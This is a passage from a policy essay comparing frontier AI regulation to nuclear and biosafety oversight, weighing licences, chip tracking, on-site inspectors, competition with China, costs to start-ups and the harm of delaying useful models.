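The pace of AI releases is a more serious problem for licences. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later. If a regulator took 18 months to review a model, the limit President Trump set for new reactors, a company working at that pace would release nearly ten more before the review ended. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that governments should start with transparency. This pace is a good reason not to copy the NRC's timetable. Inspectors based at a company could keep up better, because they would check its working practices rather than start again with every model.

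### Can inspectors keep track of software?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody can tell from a file of model weights how many copies of it exist. Some researchers propose tracking computer chips instead. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that governments could eventually check AI agreements about as well as nuclear ones if they focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few companies control the supply of the most advanced chips, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

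Chip records could help enforce a licence by showing who is able to train a very large model. They would not show whether the training is safe, or stop people from using weights that are already public.

This objection is strongest against an international agency that has to find secret projects. A national inspector at a known company can read its logs and test its sandboxes without counting every copy. Biosafety regulators face a similar problem, because a laboratory can always grow more of a pathogen. The select agent rules deal with this mainly by registering laboratories, checking their staff and controlling access.

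### Would strict rules help rivals or large companies?

Critics worry that American rules would hand China the lead because they would not bind Chinese developers. American nuclear rules did not bind other countries either, but the NRC still regulated American reactors during the Cold War because Americans lived near them. Americans would similarly benefit if AI companies in their country contained their own agents. But a reactor remains useful when another country builds a better one, while an AI developer that falls behind can lose customers and influence.

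Competitors already face some regulation. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only places that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European rules also apply to American companies that sell their models there. Because these rules require reporting but don't set a shared limit on dangerous development, the competition objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a duty to report a break-in.

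Strict rules could also protect large companies from new competitors. OpenAI can afford lawyers, auditors and a $3 billion liability promise more easily than a start-up can. If the rules cover only the largest developers, a start-up would be exempt at first, but the cost of complying would make it harder to join the leaders later. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its standards and basing fees on company size.

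Licensing could also delay or prevent useful products. A year's delay to an AI model that could help find new medicines might lead to deaths, just as cancelling a reactor can if a coal plant runs instead. Incident reports and inspections would cause much less delay than licences, because developers could normally keep working unless an inspector found a serious problem.
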